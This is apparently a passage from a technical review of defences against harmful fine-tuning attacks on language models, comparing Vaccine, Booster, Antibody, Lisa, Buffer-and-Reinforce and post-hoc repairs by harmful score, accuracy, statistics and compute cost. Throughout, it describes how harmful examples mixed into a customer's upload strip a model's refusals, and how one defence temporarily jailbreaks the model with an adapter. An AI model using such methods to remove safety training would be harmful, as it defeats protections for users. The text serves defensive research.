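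The other addition is a refusal term. The provider takes a simulated harmful step of length 0.1, then trains the shifted model to answer harmful prompts with a generic refusal such as "I cannot fulfill your request". This is meant to keep refusals likely even after some harmful training. As in Booster, the gradient calculation ignores how the simulated step depends on the weights.

The customer's job then uses the model's own tendency to refuse as a detector of harmful examples:

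1. Draw a batch of uploaded examples, each with a prompt x_i and an answer y_i.
2. Pair each prompt with a refusal y_r, drawn at random from a set of 100.
3. Compute the score r_i = log[π(y_i | x_i) / π(y_r | x_i)], where π is the probability that the current model gives to an answer.
4. Turn the scores into weights, w_i = exp(r_i) / Σ exp(r_j), which sum to 1 over the batch.
5. Update the model with the weighted sum of the examples' gradients.

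Suppose a batch has three ordinary examples with a score of 2 and one harmful example with a score of −2. The ordinary examples each get a weight of about 0.331, and the harmful one gets about 0.006. Plain SFT would give each example 0.25. The provider needs no labels or cut-off for rejecting examples, and it recalculates the weights at every step.

If the model begins to learn harmful answers, their scores rise and they get more weight, which makes the model learn them faster. The refusal term is meant to prevent this. Answer length could also be a weakness, because the formula compares the probabilities of whole answers, and each additional word makes an answer less probable. Unless the scores are adjusted for length, a long, harmless answer could score below a short refusal and lose most of its weight.

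Nguyen and colleagues added the components one at a time, using Llama2-7B with GSM8K at p = 0.2:

| Components | HS | FA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT at both stages | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| Flatness term added to alignment | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Weighting added to the customer's job | 4.4 | 13.8 |
| Refusal term added to alignment (full Antibody) | 1.2 | 15.1 |

On the 699 test prompts, unsafe answers fell from about 167 to 9. The flatness term removed about 76 of them, the weighting another 60 and the refusal term 22. The weighting also lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, so it probably suppressed some useful examples. The refusal term recovered part of that loss.

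Nguyen and colleagues did not test the weighting on a model with ordinary alignment, so its effect alone is unknown. They did test the refusal term without the weighting, by adding it to Booster and running the customer's job with plain SFT. This lowered the harmful score from 9.1 to 5.3 for an upload of 1,000 examples, but raised it from 44.5 to 48.5 for 2,500. The refusal term therefore seems to help mainly by keeping the weighting accurate. Varying λ mattered less, since full Antibody with a fixed λ had a harmful score of 2.2 on GSM8K.

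Antibody's protection hardly weakened as the harmful fraction grew. On GSM8K, its harmful score rose from 1.0 with a clean upload to 1.3 at p = 0.25, while Booster's rose from 1.4 to 13.5 and Lisa's from 1.0 to 8.2. Antibody also worked better with little alignment data. With 1,000 alignment examples and a harmful set of the same size, its harmful score averaged 6.4 over SST2, AGNEWS and GSM8K, compared with 39.3 for Booster. A provider with little safety data therefore has more to gain from defending during fine-tuning.

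AlpacaEval is again the exception. Antibody scored 24.2, better than Booster but worse than Lisa, which scored 11.4. Antibody and Lisa had almost the same accuracy (58.1 and 57.6), and SFT was more accurate than both, at 61.4. This result, though from a single run, weakens the paper's claim that Antibody is the only method to defend successfully while adapting to varied tasks. AlpacaEval's long answers may have made the weights less reliable, though the paper does not test this.

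### Harmful data from another source

In most of these experiments, the provider's and the attacker's harmful data both come from BeaverTails, so overfitting to the provider's examples would not show up. Nguyen and colleagues ran one test with PureBad, a separate collection of 100 harmful prompts and answers. Antibody gave these examples lower scores than the ordinary ones before fine-tuning, and the gap widened afterwards. This suggests that the weighting can distinguish unfamiliar harmful data from ordinary data. The test measured only the scores, not how safely the finished model answered.

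Ham and colleagues made the difference in sources part of their standard setup. The provider's harmful prompts came from the dataset that Sheshadri and colleagues used for latent adversarial training, and the customer's came from BeaverTails. The customer uploaded 1,000 examples for GSM8K at p = 0.1. The results for three alignment-stage methods and their own method, Buffer-and-Reinforce, were:

| Method | HS | FA |
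|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 57.2 | 37.9 |
| Vaccine | 60.9 | 27.4 |
| Booster | 58.1 | 40.0 |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 8.4 | 77.5 |

Buffer-and-Reinforce attaches a removable adapter that makes the model comply with harmful requests while the customer's fine-tuning job runs, so the model has little left to learn from the harmful examples. After the job, the provider removes the adapter and merges in another one trained to restore refusals.

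Ham and colleagues attribute the poor results of the three alignment-stage methods to the difference in data and to weaker starting weights. The comparison cannot establish either explanation, because the methods do not seem to have started from the same model. Ham and colleagues say they ran the alignment-stage methods on LLaMA3-8B, but the figures for Buffer-and-Reinforce are identical to its results on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and behave safely. Before fine-tuning on any customer data, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct scored 62.8 on GSM8K, higher than any of the three alignment-stage models scored after fine-tuning.

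If the three methods started from the plain LLaMA3-8B, much of the accuracy gap reflects a weaker starting model. If they started from the Instruct version instead, realigning it cut its mathematics score by more than a third. That would be a serious argument against retraining a finished commercial model, but confirming it would require a model realigned with plain SFT on the same data, which the table does not include.

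Ham and colleagues also tuned the methods unevenly. They report a search over settings for most of the fine-tuning-stage and post-fine-tuning methods, but none for RepNoise, Vaccine or Booster. Settings can change the results greatly. In their search, strengthening Lisa's proximal term from 0.01 to 10 cut its harmful score from 73.6 to 26.8, and in the Booster paper, changing the simulated step from 0.1 to 0.5 raised Booster's harmful score from 8.3 to 72.4. Ham and colleagues also used a LoRA scaling factor of 64 at rank 32, while the Booster experiments used 4 at the same rank. The same change in the trained matrices therefore moves the model 16 times as far in their setup, so settings suited to the Booster experiments might not suit it.

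The test also lacks a control in which the provider's and the customer's harmful data match. If Booster did well only when the data matched, overfitting would be the likely cause. Ham and colleagues ran this check only for their own method, Buffer-and-Reinforce, and matching the data did not help. The harmful score was 13.5 when the adapters trained on BeaverTails, the matching dataset, and 8.4 when they trained on the other one. Ham and colleagues attribute the higher score to BeaverTails producing a weaker temporary jailbreak.

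Three methods that work in different ways all had harmful scores between 57 and 61, although Booster had been far ahead of the other two in its own tests. Something shared by all three runs probably removed Booster's advantage. Unfamiliar harmful data is a plausible cause, as are the starting model and the settings. An undefended Instruct model scored higher, at 75.2, after the same attack, but that gap is hard to interpret because the starting models differed.

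Unfamiliar data may also weaken defences that act later. Lisa trains the model on the provider's own alignment data, and Surgery computes its penalty on simulated harmful examples from the provider. In *Surgery*, Liu and colleagues measured a harmful score for Lisa of 14.8 at p = 0.1 and 20.1 at p = 0.4 when the provider's and the user's harmful examples came from the same collection. Ham and colleagues measured 29.9 at p = 0.1 and 64.0 at p = 0.5 when the examples came from separate sources. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

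### Repairing the finished model

A provider can also wait until the job is over. A repair of this kind does not depend on predicting how training will go, and Nguyen and colleagues note that it gives the provider more control over the safety of what it releases. The main experiments by Ham and colleagues include three such methods. SafeLoRA projects the customer's LoRA update onto the difference between an aligned and an unaligned model wherever the two point in sufficiently different directions. Antidote removes weights that it identifies as harmful. Panacea adds a change to the weights, chosen to raise the loss on harmful answers. All the models in this comparison started from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, and the task was GSM8K:

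| Method | When it acts | HS, p = 0 | HS, p = 0.1 | HS, p = 0.5 | FA, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | No defence | 33.0 | 75.2 | 80.7 | 69.0 |
| LDIFS | During | 16.6 | 16.4 | 16.9 | 74.1 |
| Lisa | During | 14.7 | 29.9 | 64.0 | 69.5 |
| SafeLoRA | After | 20.0 | 26.6 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| Antidote | After | 22.2 | 27.2 | 49.8 | 75.0 |
| Panacea | After | 19.9 | 36.2 | 52.5 | 67.1 |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | During and after | 8.7 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 76.6 |

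At p = 0.1, SafeLoRA and Antidote removed most of the harm without reducing accuracy. At p = 0.5, however, all three repairs left the model giving unsafe answers to at least two in five harmful prompts, so access to the finished model evidently does not guarantee a good repair. Antidote and Panacea were also unreliable at that level, with harmful scores varying by 20 points or more across three random seeds.

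LDIFS penalises changes in the model's internal representations, and here its harmful score varied little with the harmful fraction. On Qwen3-4B, however, it scored 71.0 against 72.2 for SFT, so it gave almost no protection. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that limiting drift is not a dependable safeguard.

### Combining early and late defences

Supporters of alignment-stage defence reply that their methods leave the customer's fine-tuning job unchanged. The provider runs plain SFT, with no alignment data to mix in, penalty to tune or weights to calculate, and applies the defence once instead of at every request. Supporters can also point out that the two strongest later-stage methods depend on work done in advance. Antibody's flatness term, which acts before any upload, accounts for nearly half of the method's total reduction in the harmful score on GSM8K and also raised accuracy.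 Buffer-and-Reinforce trains both of its adapters before the service opens and reuses them for every customer.

The more constructive reply is to use both kinds of defence. A provider can align the model with Booster and then run the customer's fine-tuning job with Lisa, without changing either method.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this combination on Llama2-7B at p = 0.2. The harmful scores were:

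| Customer's task | SFT | Lisa | Booster | Booster and Lisa | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 36.3 | 22.9 | 14.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| AGNEWS | 34.6 | 20.9 | 15.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 23.9 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Lisa and Booster reinforce each other. On SST2, Lisa alone left 63% of SFT's harmful score and Booster alone left 39%. If their effects simply multiplied, about 25% would remain, a score of 9.0, but the actual score with both was 2.5. A likely reason is that Booster flattens the harmful loss only in a small region around the aligned weights, and Lisa's proximal term helps keep the model inside that region. Nguyen and colleagues do not test this explanation, but a simple test would be to measure how far the weights move with and without Lisa.

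Adding Lisa to Booster lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on SST2, 3.2 on AGNEWS and 4.0 on GSM8K, where the drop was more than half of Booster's lead over Lisa. The size of the drop depends on the model. With Gemma2-9B, adding Lisa cut the average harmful score over the three tasks from 23.3 to 2.7 and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. The combination was also safer than Antibody, which averaged 4.7 on the same model because it scored 11.3 on SST2.

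## How much task accuracy is given up, and how firm the figures are

In the Vaccine paper, Huang and colleagues report a loss of up to 1.8 points in task accuracy, which they call negligible. In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues report accuracy about equal to that of plain SFT, or higher. Both claims rest largely on classifying film reviews and news items, which language models learn easily. Vaccine loses more accuracy on school mathematics. Booster shows no clear loss on any task, but its safety depends heavily on settings that the provider must fix in advance.

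### Vaccine's trade-off

Vaccine's strength depends on ρ, the limit on the total length of the shift added to the embeddings. Huang and colleagues tried six values on Llama2-7B, with SST2 as the customer's task:

| ρ | HS (%) | FA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.4 | 94.4 |
| 0.1 | 56.8 | 95.0 |
| 1 | 54.4 | 94.4 |
| 2 | 49.0 | 93.6 |
| 5 | 46.2 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 44.2 | 89.0 |

Across the whole range of values, the harmful score falls by 10.2 points and accuracy by 5.4. Values up to 1 make no visible difference. Raising the value from 1 to 5 lowers the harmful score by 8.2 points and accuracy by 1.6, but raising it from 5 to 10 lowers the harmful score by only 2.0 points and accuracy by 3.8. The best compromise seems to be near 5. Booster, a later paper from the same group, also uses 5 for its Vaccine baseline.

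As a control, they replaced the computed perturbation with random Gaussian noise:

| Variance of the noise | HS (%) | FA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 56.4 | 93.8 |
| 0.005 | 56.0 | 73.8 |
| 0.01 | 53.6 | 69.6 |
| 0.1 | 37.2 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 16.6 | 46.6 |

Random noise severely reduces accuracy well before it improves safety. At a noise variance of 0.005, the model is 19.8 points less accurate than one trained with Vaccine at ρ = 2, and its harmful score is 7.0 points higher. The lowest harmful score in either table, 16.6, comes from a model that classifies film reviews with below-chance accuracy, so a harmful score means little without the accuracy figure.

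Geometry may explain why the direction of a shift matters so much. To first order, a shift changes the loss only through its component along the gradient. A random shift of length r in d dimensions typically has a component of about r/√d in any given direction. Llama2-7B represents each token with 4,096 numbers at each layer, so random noise on one token's embedding must be about 64 times as long as a gradient-based shift to change the loss by as much. The noise's components in other directions disturb whatever else the embedding encodes.

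A provider can also make Vaccine safer by running the customer's fine-tuning job with EWC, which penalises changes to weights that matter for alignment. On SST2, a penalty strength of 10⁹ lowered the harmful score from 48.2 to 44.6 and accuracy from 93.8 to 92.2, a better trade-off than raising ρ from 2 to 10. At 10¹², the harmful score was 43.0, but accuracy fell to 54.4 because the penalty left the model little freedom to learn. On GSM8K, the 10⁹ penalty did not improve safety.

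Vaccine's accuracy loss also varies with the number of examples uploaded. At p = 0.05 on SST2, it trailed SFT by 2.2 points with 500 examples and by 0.6 with 2,500, presumably because a longer job gives the model more time to catch up. The 2.2-point loss exceeds the stated maximum of 1.8, as does the 3.0-point loss on GSM8K in the paper's comparison of adapter designs.

Harmful examples also shrink the accuracy gap. Vaccine trailed SFT by 1.6 points on a clean upload and by 0.6 at p = 0.1, but led by 0.8 at p = 0.2. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on partly harmful data may erase a small negative effect of the perturbation while weakening alignment. The headline comparison at p = 0.1 therefore slightly understates the loss for an honest customer, whose upload would be clean.

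### Booster's sensitivity to its settings

Booster has two main settings: α, the length of the simulated harmful step, and λ, the weight of the added term. Huang and colleagues varied each in turn, along with the number of harmful examples used in alignment. The standard configuration has α = 0.1, λ = 5 and 5,000 harmful examples. On Llama2-7B with SST2 and p = 0.1, the results include:

| Setting varied | Value | HS (%) | FA (%) |
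|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0 | 31.8 | 93.4 |
| α | 0.01 | 4.7 | 92.8 |
| α | 0.1 | 8.3 | 93.2 |
| α | 0.5 | 72.4 | 92.7 |
| α | 1 | 78.0 | 89.1 |
| λ | 0.1 | 25.6 | 93.4 |
| λ | 20 | 5.2 | 93.5 |
| λ | 50 | 23.4 | 93.6 |
| λ | 100 | 77.2 | 93.6 |
| Harmful examples | 5 | 65.9 | 94.2 |
| Harmful examples | 10 | 61.0 | 93.1 |
| Harmful examples | 20 | 54.0 | 93.8 |
| Harmful examples | 50 | 5.1 | 91.9 |
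| Harmful examples | 100 | 2.3 | 93.0 |
| Harmful examples | 500 | 5.0 | 93.2 |
| Harmful examples | 5,000 | 4.0 | 93.5 |

Booster's accuracy barely changes across the settings shown, while its harmful score ranges from 2.3 to 78.0. Unlike Vaccine, it does not steadily trade accuracy for safety. It works within a certain range of settings and fails outside it. A badly configured Booster is much worse than no defence, since plain SFT scored 33.7 under the same attack. Accuracy does not reveal this failure. At λ = 100, the model was unsafe on more than three in four prompts, yet its accuracy was the joint highest of the λ settings shown.

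Huang and colleagues attribute the failure at large α to unstable training and to a simulated step too long to resemble a real one. A more specific cause may lie in the update rule, which adds λ(g − g′), where g and g′ are the harmful gradients before and after the simulated step. The g term alone would train the model to give harmful answers, and g′ cancels less of it as the step gets longer.

In the earlier example with one weight, the remainder g − g′ grows from 0.4 at α = 0.1 to 2 at α = 0.5. At α = 1, the simulated step lands at the bottom of the curve, where g′ = 0, so the remainder is the whole harmful gradient of 4. Multiplied by λ = 5, that remainder could overwhelm the safety training, and a very large λ could do the same at a small α. If this is what happened, the failed models were already harmful when alignment ended, and measuring their harmful score before any upload would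 show this.

In the table, both α = 0.01 and λ = 20 gave lower harmful scores than the default settings, so the headline result does not seem to come from picking the best-scoring configuration. Huang and colleagues note that the best values differ between customer tasks, but the provider has to choose one set before knowing what customers will upload. They kept the same values for all four tasks in their tests.

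The amount of harmful data matters less once there is enough of it, and fifty examples were enough while twenty were not. This may be because the model memorises so small a set. Over 10,000 steps with ten harmful examples each, a model with only twenty is trained on each one about 5,000 times. Once it has memorised them, the added term becomes small without protecting anything else. Even so, the drop from 54.0 to 5.1 is very abrupt, and runs with 30 and 40 examples would show whether the threshold is real.

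### Why a defence can appear to raise accuracy

Booster's accuracy on SST2, averaged over five harmful fractions, was 93.0, compared with 90.4 for SFT. Nearly all of that lead comes from the clean upload, where SFT reached only 81.5 and Booster 92.9. On the four poisoned uploads, the average lead was about half a point. At a harmful fraction of 0.1, Booster also led by a wide margin with 500 examples, scoring 92.7 to SFT's 85.4, but with 1,000 or more the lead averaged 0.9 points.

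Huang and colleagues conjecture that SFT scores low on the clean upload because the model has over-learned refusal. If so, Booster's added term may help by keeping training from concentrating on the alignment loss alone. Training on harmful examples would also weaken the SFT model's tendency to refuse, which would explain why its accuracy rises from 81.5 to 91.7 when 5% of the upload is harmful.

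The conjecture would be easy to check from the answers to the test reviews that SFT got wrong after the clean upload, about 161 of 872. It holds if most of those answers were refusals rather than wrong labels, but the paper gives only the total.

Even if the conjecture is right, the gain depends as much on the baseline as on Booster. RepNoise and Vaccine also recovered most of the lost accuracy on the clean upload, scoring 90.3 and 90.8. In the Vaccine experiments, which used different alignment data, SFT scored 94.2 on a clean upload, so there was no lost accuracy to recover. A provider whose model refuses too much could try shorter alignment, or add harmless questions with helpful answers to the alignment data, before adopting a defence against fine-tuning attacks.

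### Mathematics before and after the customer's job

To check whether the defences damage a model's general abilities, Huang and colleagues tested Gemma2-9B on GSM8K straight after alignment. This corresponds to what Rosati and colleagues call stability. The paper also gives the same model's accuracy after fine-tuning on GSM8K with p = 0.1:

| Alignment method | HS before the job | GSM8K accuracy before | GSM8K accuracy after |
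|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.5 | 13.8 | 59.5 |
| RepNoise | 0.9 | 12.8 | 57.1 |
| Vaccine | 0.6 | 9.5 | 52.5 |
| Booster | 0.7 | 13.4 | 58.4 |

Booster stays close to SFT both before and after the customer's fine-tuning. Vaccine is 4.3 points behind SFT before fine-tuning and 7.0 behind afterwards, so fine-tuning does not recover the lost accuracy. The comparison omits Gemma2-9B as it was before alignment, so it does not show how much accuracy is lost to alignment itself. That loss may be large. About 900 worked problems can hardly teach a model most of school mathematics, so the rise from 13.8 to 59.5 suggests that the aligned model already had much of the ability but was not using it.

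The pattern extends to the other models:

| Model and task (p = 0.1) | SFT: FA | Vaccine: FA | Booster: FA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, SST2 | 93.1 | 93.7 | 93.2 |
| Gemma2-9B, SST2 | 94.5 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Qwen2-7B, SST2 | 94.8 | 92.6 | 95.6 |
| Llama2-7B, GSM8K | 16.1 | 13.6 | 18.1 |
| Gemma2-9B, GSM8K | 59.5 | 52.5 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | 66.8 | 63.6 | 70.0 |

Averaged over the three models, Vaccine scores 0.8 points below SFT on SST2 and 4.2 points below it on GSM8K. The GSM8K loss on Llama2-7B and Gemma2-9B is between a tenth and a sixth of SFT's accuracy. Booster's average is level with SFT's on SST2 and 1.4 points higher on GSM8K.

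A survey of fine-tuning security by Li and colleagues offers outside evidence on Vaccine, but the results are hard to interpret. They applied Vaccine to three models of one to four billion parameters, then wrote a backdoor directly into the weights and measured accuracy on ordinary inputs. Accuracy was 4 to 6 points higher than in undefended models with the same backdoor in four of six cases, and much lower in the other two. Llama-1B fell from 61.7 to 49.3 on SST2, and Llama-3B from 32.3 to 12.6 on AGNEWS. Qwen-4B, the most accurate of the three, improved on both tasks, and Li and colleagues suggest that more capable models withstand defensive training better. The test did not include customer fine-tuning, so it covers only stability, and the backdoor edit may have interacted with Vaccine's training.

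### What film reviews and news items can show

Sentiment and news classification can reveal a defence that stops a model from learning at all or makes it ignore instructions. EWC made some of the models in the Vaccine experiments ignore instructions. When asked to sort an article about television coverage of the Olympics into one of four categories, one model wrote about the 2018 Winter Games instead. The test counts such an answer as wrong, whatever the model understood.

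Smaller losses are hard to detect on these tasks because the model has so little left to learn. A Llama2-7B with no safety training reached 95.6 on SST2 after fine-tuning on the clean upload, compared with 94.2 after SFT alignment and 92.6 with Vaccine. On AGNEWS, the corresponding figures in the four-task comparison were 90.0, 89.2 and 89.2. On GSM8K they were 27.8, 23.4 and 22.4, so SFT alignment lowered accuracy by 4.4 points and Vaccine by a further 1.0. Comparing Vaccine only with SFT alignment leaves out the first of these losses, which matters to a customer who wants to know how well the model can learn.

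A model can also get a plausible score on a two-label task without having learned it. In their test of Lisa, Li and colleagues fine-tuned three different models on SST2 with plain SFT, and all three scored exactly 53.0. A model that gave every review the same label would score about that. Lisa's scores in the same test, between 52.8 and 55.4, therefore provide almost no evidence about whether Lisa preserves adaptability.

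AlpacaEval is closer to what customers want from an assistant, but its test set is small. The Booster paper gives its size as 122 items, though the published percentages instead fit 104 comparisons with half a point for a tie. With so few, a difference between two methods has a standard error of almost seven points, so SFT's 45.7 and Booster's 45.2 cannot show whether Booster helps or harms open-ended answers. Huang and colleagues used a similar measure for Vaccine, the rate at which its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model. They printed one of Vaccine's answers, on how to do leg raises, which opens with the stray word "Sports", one of the four AGNEWS labels.

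None of the four tasks requires a model to learn and retain facts about a company's products, write working code or use tools over many steps. Good results on SST2 and AGNEWS support the modest claim that the protected model can still learn a format and apply an ability it already has.

### Baselines that do not match

The two papers share their main task, their base model, the size of the upload and the default harmful fraction. For plain SFT at p = 0.1, one reports a harmful score of 55.2 and the other 33.7. Much of the set-up behind those numbers differs:

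| | Vaccine experiments | Booster experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment examples | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Source of alignment data | BeaverTails | Enriched version of BeaverTails |
| Alignment passes and batch size | 50 passes, batches of 5 | 20 passes, batches of 10 |
| Alignment learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| LoRA rank | 8 | 32 |
| Steps on 1,000 uploaded examples | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Prompts behind HS | 500 | 1,000 |
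| SST2 items behind FA | 500 | 872 |
| SFT, clean upload: HS and FA | 48.6 and 94.2 | 1.3 and 81.5 |
| SFT, p = 0.1: HS and FA | 55.2 and 94.4 | 33.7 and 93.1 |

The alignment data probably matter most, because changing the alignment set moved SFT's score so much in the tests by Liu and colleagues. The starting point also changes what the test measures. The Vaccine experiments mostly compare how well the models were aligned, while the Booster experiments mostly compare how well they resist forgetting.

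Vaccine's lead over SFT may have existed before the customer's fine-tuning began. Vaccine's aligned model scored 43.8 at that point. The Vaccine paper gives no matching score for SFT, but the EWC results suggest one. An SFT-aligned model fine-tuned with EWC scored exactly 50.6 at every harmful fraction and upload size, which may mean that the EWC penalty kept its answers to harmful prompts almost unchanged. If SFT started near 50.6, Vaccine was already about 6.8 points ahead before the attack, compared with 7.0 points afterwards.

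Differences between methods are more consistent across papers than the raw scores. At p = 0.05, Vaccine beat SFT by 9.8 points in both papers, and at p = 0.1 by 7.0 in one and 5.4 in the other. However, the 9.8-point difference meant 19% fewer unsafe answers in one paper and 45% fewer in the other, so the point difference alone does not show the relative reduction.

A third baseline widens the range further. Li and colleagues mixed 200 harmful examples into 2,000 for SST2, and plain SFT scored between 88.5 and 90.0 on models of one to four billion parameters. In the Booster experiments, Llama2-7B scored 74.0 with the same upload size and p = 0.1.

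### Sampling error and repeated runs

If a model's true rate of unsafe answers is q, a sample of n prompts gives a standard error of

√(q(1 − q)/n).

Vaccine's score of 48.2 on 500 prompts has a standard error of √(0.482 × 0.518/500), or 2.2 points, and SFT's 55.2 has the same error. The standard error of the difference is √(2.2² + 2.2²), or about 3.2 points. The measured gap of 7.0 points is 2.2 standard errors, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.8 to 13.2. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about once in 40 comparisons.

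This treats the two sets of prompts as independent. If both models answered the same 500, which is likely, a paired test is more sensitive because it uses only the prompts where the models differ. Let b be the number of prompts on which only SFT was unsafe and c the number on which only Vaccine was. The test statistic is (b − c)/√(b + c), and b − c is 35. The statistic would be 3.5, which is strong evidence, if the models differed on 100 prompts, but 2.2 again if they differed on 250. The published totals are not enough to tell which is closer.

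Vaccine's accuracy of 93.8% is below SFT's 94.4% by only three reviews out of 500. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 2.3, so the true loss could be negligible or large enough for a customer to notice. The evidence of a loss is firmer on GSM8K, where Vaccine's 7.0-point loss with Gemma2-9B is about three standard errors and its average loss over three models is nearly four. Booster's average gain on GSM8K is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

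The gap between scores of 8.3 and 33.7 on 1,000 prompts is almost 15 standard errors, so Booster's main safety result is very unlikely to be due to sampling error. In the same experiment, Booster classified only one more film review correctly than SFT.

These calculations account only for the choice of test items. Retraining a model with a different random seed also changes its scores, and the Booster results suggest by how much. Booster's harmful score was 8.3 in the standard test but 4.0 in the sweep over harmful examples, with the same number of examples (5,000). The difference is about four standard errors, too large for test sampling to explain. Either something undocumented changed between the runs or retraining can halve the score. In both cases, a lead of four or five points from one run is weak evidence that one method is better.

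The repeats in the Vaccine experiments agree more closely. Under what appear to be the same settings, Vaccine scored 48.2, 48.9 and 49.0, and SFT 55.2 and 55.7. A single run on 500 prompts can only give multiples of 0.2, so the 48.9 and 55.7 may be averages of two runs or come from a different number of prompts. The main comparison table also gives VLGuard's average harmful score as 60.2, but its five scores average 52.3. This error and a similar one for another baseline don't affect Vaccine's own numbers.

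Neither paper gives error bars. Huang and colleagues answered the NeurIPS conference checklist's question about statistical significance by saying that their experiments across many attack settings, sample sizes and datasets should suffice. Their results give this some support, since Vaccine had a lower harmful score than SFT in every one of those settings. But one aligned model can be used for all the tests on a given base model. If the researchers reused it, as would be natural, a single lucky alignment run would improve all of those results. Only repeating the alignment can rule that out. Nguyen and colleagues averaged over three seeds in their retest, and Vaccine's advantage on SST2 disappeared while Booster's remained.

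### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive test of accuracy would start from one capable model and align copies of it with SFT, Vaccine and Booster on identical data. Including an unaligned copy would show how much accuracy is lost to alignment itself. Each method would need at least five alignment runs with different seeds, and several customer fine-tuning jobs on each resulting model. The customer tasks should be ones the model cannot already do even when shown examples of the right format, such as writing code for an unfamiliar library or following a company's support procedures.

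The main comparison should use clean uploads, because those are what honest customers send and because harmful examples can hide a loss of accuracy. It should record accuracy throughout fine-tuning as well as at the end, since two models can reach the same final accuracy even if one needs twice as many steps. It should also count refusals of harmless requests separately from wrong answers, to show whether a gain comes from better learning or fewer refusals.

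The test sets would have to be much larger to detect small losses in accuracy reliably. Comparing two models with 80% power takes about 9,500 test items per model to detect a fall from 94% to 93%, and about 4,200 to detect a fall from 60% to 57%. Using the same items for both models would reduce these numbers.

A fair comparison also requires choosing each method's settings on separate tasks and then keeping them fixed. Plotting accuracy against harmful score for several settings of each method would show which gives up less accuracy at the same level of safety, which single points such as 48.2 and 93.8 cannot show. The researchers should state in advance how large a loss they consider negligible. If that is one point, a claim of negligible loss holds only if the whole 95% interval for the loss, including variation between training runs, lies below one point.

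## Whether the defence is as cheap as claimed

A defence can require extra computing time, GPU memory and staff work. Vaccine doubles the time that safety training takes, and Booster more than triples it. In tests on Llama2-7B, Vaccine added about half an hour and Booster 80 minutes. Huang and colleagues call Booster's overhead "not unacceptable" because the provider incurs it only once. That is fair for the short safety training they timed. For a commercial model, whether the overhead is acceptable depends mostly on how long the safety training takes, how often the provider repeats it and how many customers use the result.

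### Training time

Most of the time in training goes on forward and backward passes, so the number of passes per step should predict how much a defence slows alignment. Huang and colleagues measured the following:

| Method | Passes per step | Alignment time (hours) | Time relative to SFT | Alignment memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 0.54 | 1.0 | 49.33 |
| Vaccine | 2 | 1.06 | 2.0 | 50.52 |
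| Booster | 3 | 1.86 | 3.4 | 57.86 |
| RepNoise | Not stated | 2.69 | 5.0 | 72.47 |

With all four methods, the customer's job then took 0.10 hours and used 40.01 GB of memory. Vaccine took almost exactly twice as long as SFT, which matches its two passes. Booster took about 14 minutes more than three times as long as SFT. Some of that extra time goes to shifting the weights for the simulated step and restoring them, and the harmful examples may also be longer than the safe ones.

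Booster's advantage over RepNoise is less certain than the table suggests. In the Vaccine paper's timings on four OPT models, RepNoise took 2.2 to 2.4 times as long as SFT, not five times. At 2.4 times SFT's time, RepNoise would have taken about 1.3 hours here, less than Booster.

The added training time also depends on the recipe. On an A100 GPU, each Llama2-7B alignment step in the Vaccine experiments took 0.37 seconds with SFT and 0.73 seconds with Vaccine. Over that recipe's 20,000 steps, Vaccine added two hours, almost four times the 0.52 hours it added in the Booster experiments.

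Combining Vaccine with Booster takes four passes per step, and Akram and colleagues give the same count for their version. If the extra times add up, alignment would take 0.54 + 0.52 + 1.32 = 2.38 hours, or 4.4 times as long as SFT. The combination was only slightly safer than Booster alone.

### Memory

*Targeted Vaccine* presents Vaccine as a method with a large memory overhead, whereas Huang and colleagues report that it needs only about 0.1 GB more than SFT. Both descriptions fit the measurements, because one refers to the total memory and the other to the increase over SFT. Three sets of experiments on Llama2-7B give these figures:

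| Experiments | SFT (GB) | Vaccine (GB) | Increase (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 38.45 | 38.57 | 0.12 |
| T-Vaccine | 33.76 | 34.25 | 0.49 |
| Booster | 49.33 | 50.52 | 1.19 |

The increase in memory never exceeds 2.4%. It comes mainly from storing the perturbations, which are the same size as the embeddings. With 32 layers, 4,096 numbers per token, two bytes per number and ten examples per batch, the perturbations take up about 2.6 MB per token position, so examples of 200 tokens would need about 0.5 GB. This is close to the increase in the T-Vaccine experiments. The Vaccine experiments used batches of five, which halves the memory needed for the perturbations.

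T-Vaccine gives two reasons for Vaccine's memory use. Vaccine stores activations (intermediate results needed for the backward pass) and gradients for every layer, and it also stores a perturbation for every layer. But ordinary SFT already stores activations and gradients for every layer it trains, so only the perturbations require extra memory.

T-Vaccine used 23.45 GB of memory, 10.80 GB less than Vaccine and 10.31 GB less than SFT. Removing the perturbations entirely could save at most 0.49 GB, the difference between Vaccine and SFT, so nearly all of the saving comes from training only eight layers at a time and freezing the other 24. An SFT run that froze layers in the same way would probably save almost as much, but the paper does not include one.

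Freezing three quarters of the layers cut total memory use by only 31%. All the weights stay in memory, frozen or not, and take up about 13 GB at two bytes each. A frozen layer above a trained one also has to pass the gradient down, so it must keep some of its activations. Memory use rose from 20.97 GB with five trained layers to 29.80 GB with fifteen.

On the three models with about seven billion parameters, T-Vaccine needed between 23.45 and 23.87 GB of memory, just under the 24 GB on consumer cards such as the RTX 4090. The researchers present this as a main advantage, but they ran the experiments on a 48 GB card, and a small difference in software or example length could push memory use above 24 GB. The saving might still be decisive for a university group. It matters less to a commercial provider with 80 GB cards, which can also hold Booster's 57.86 GB.

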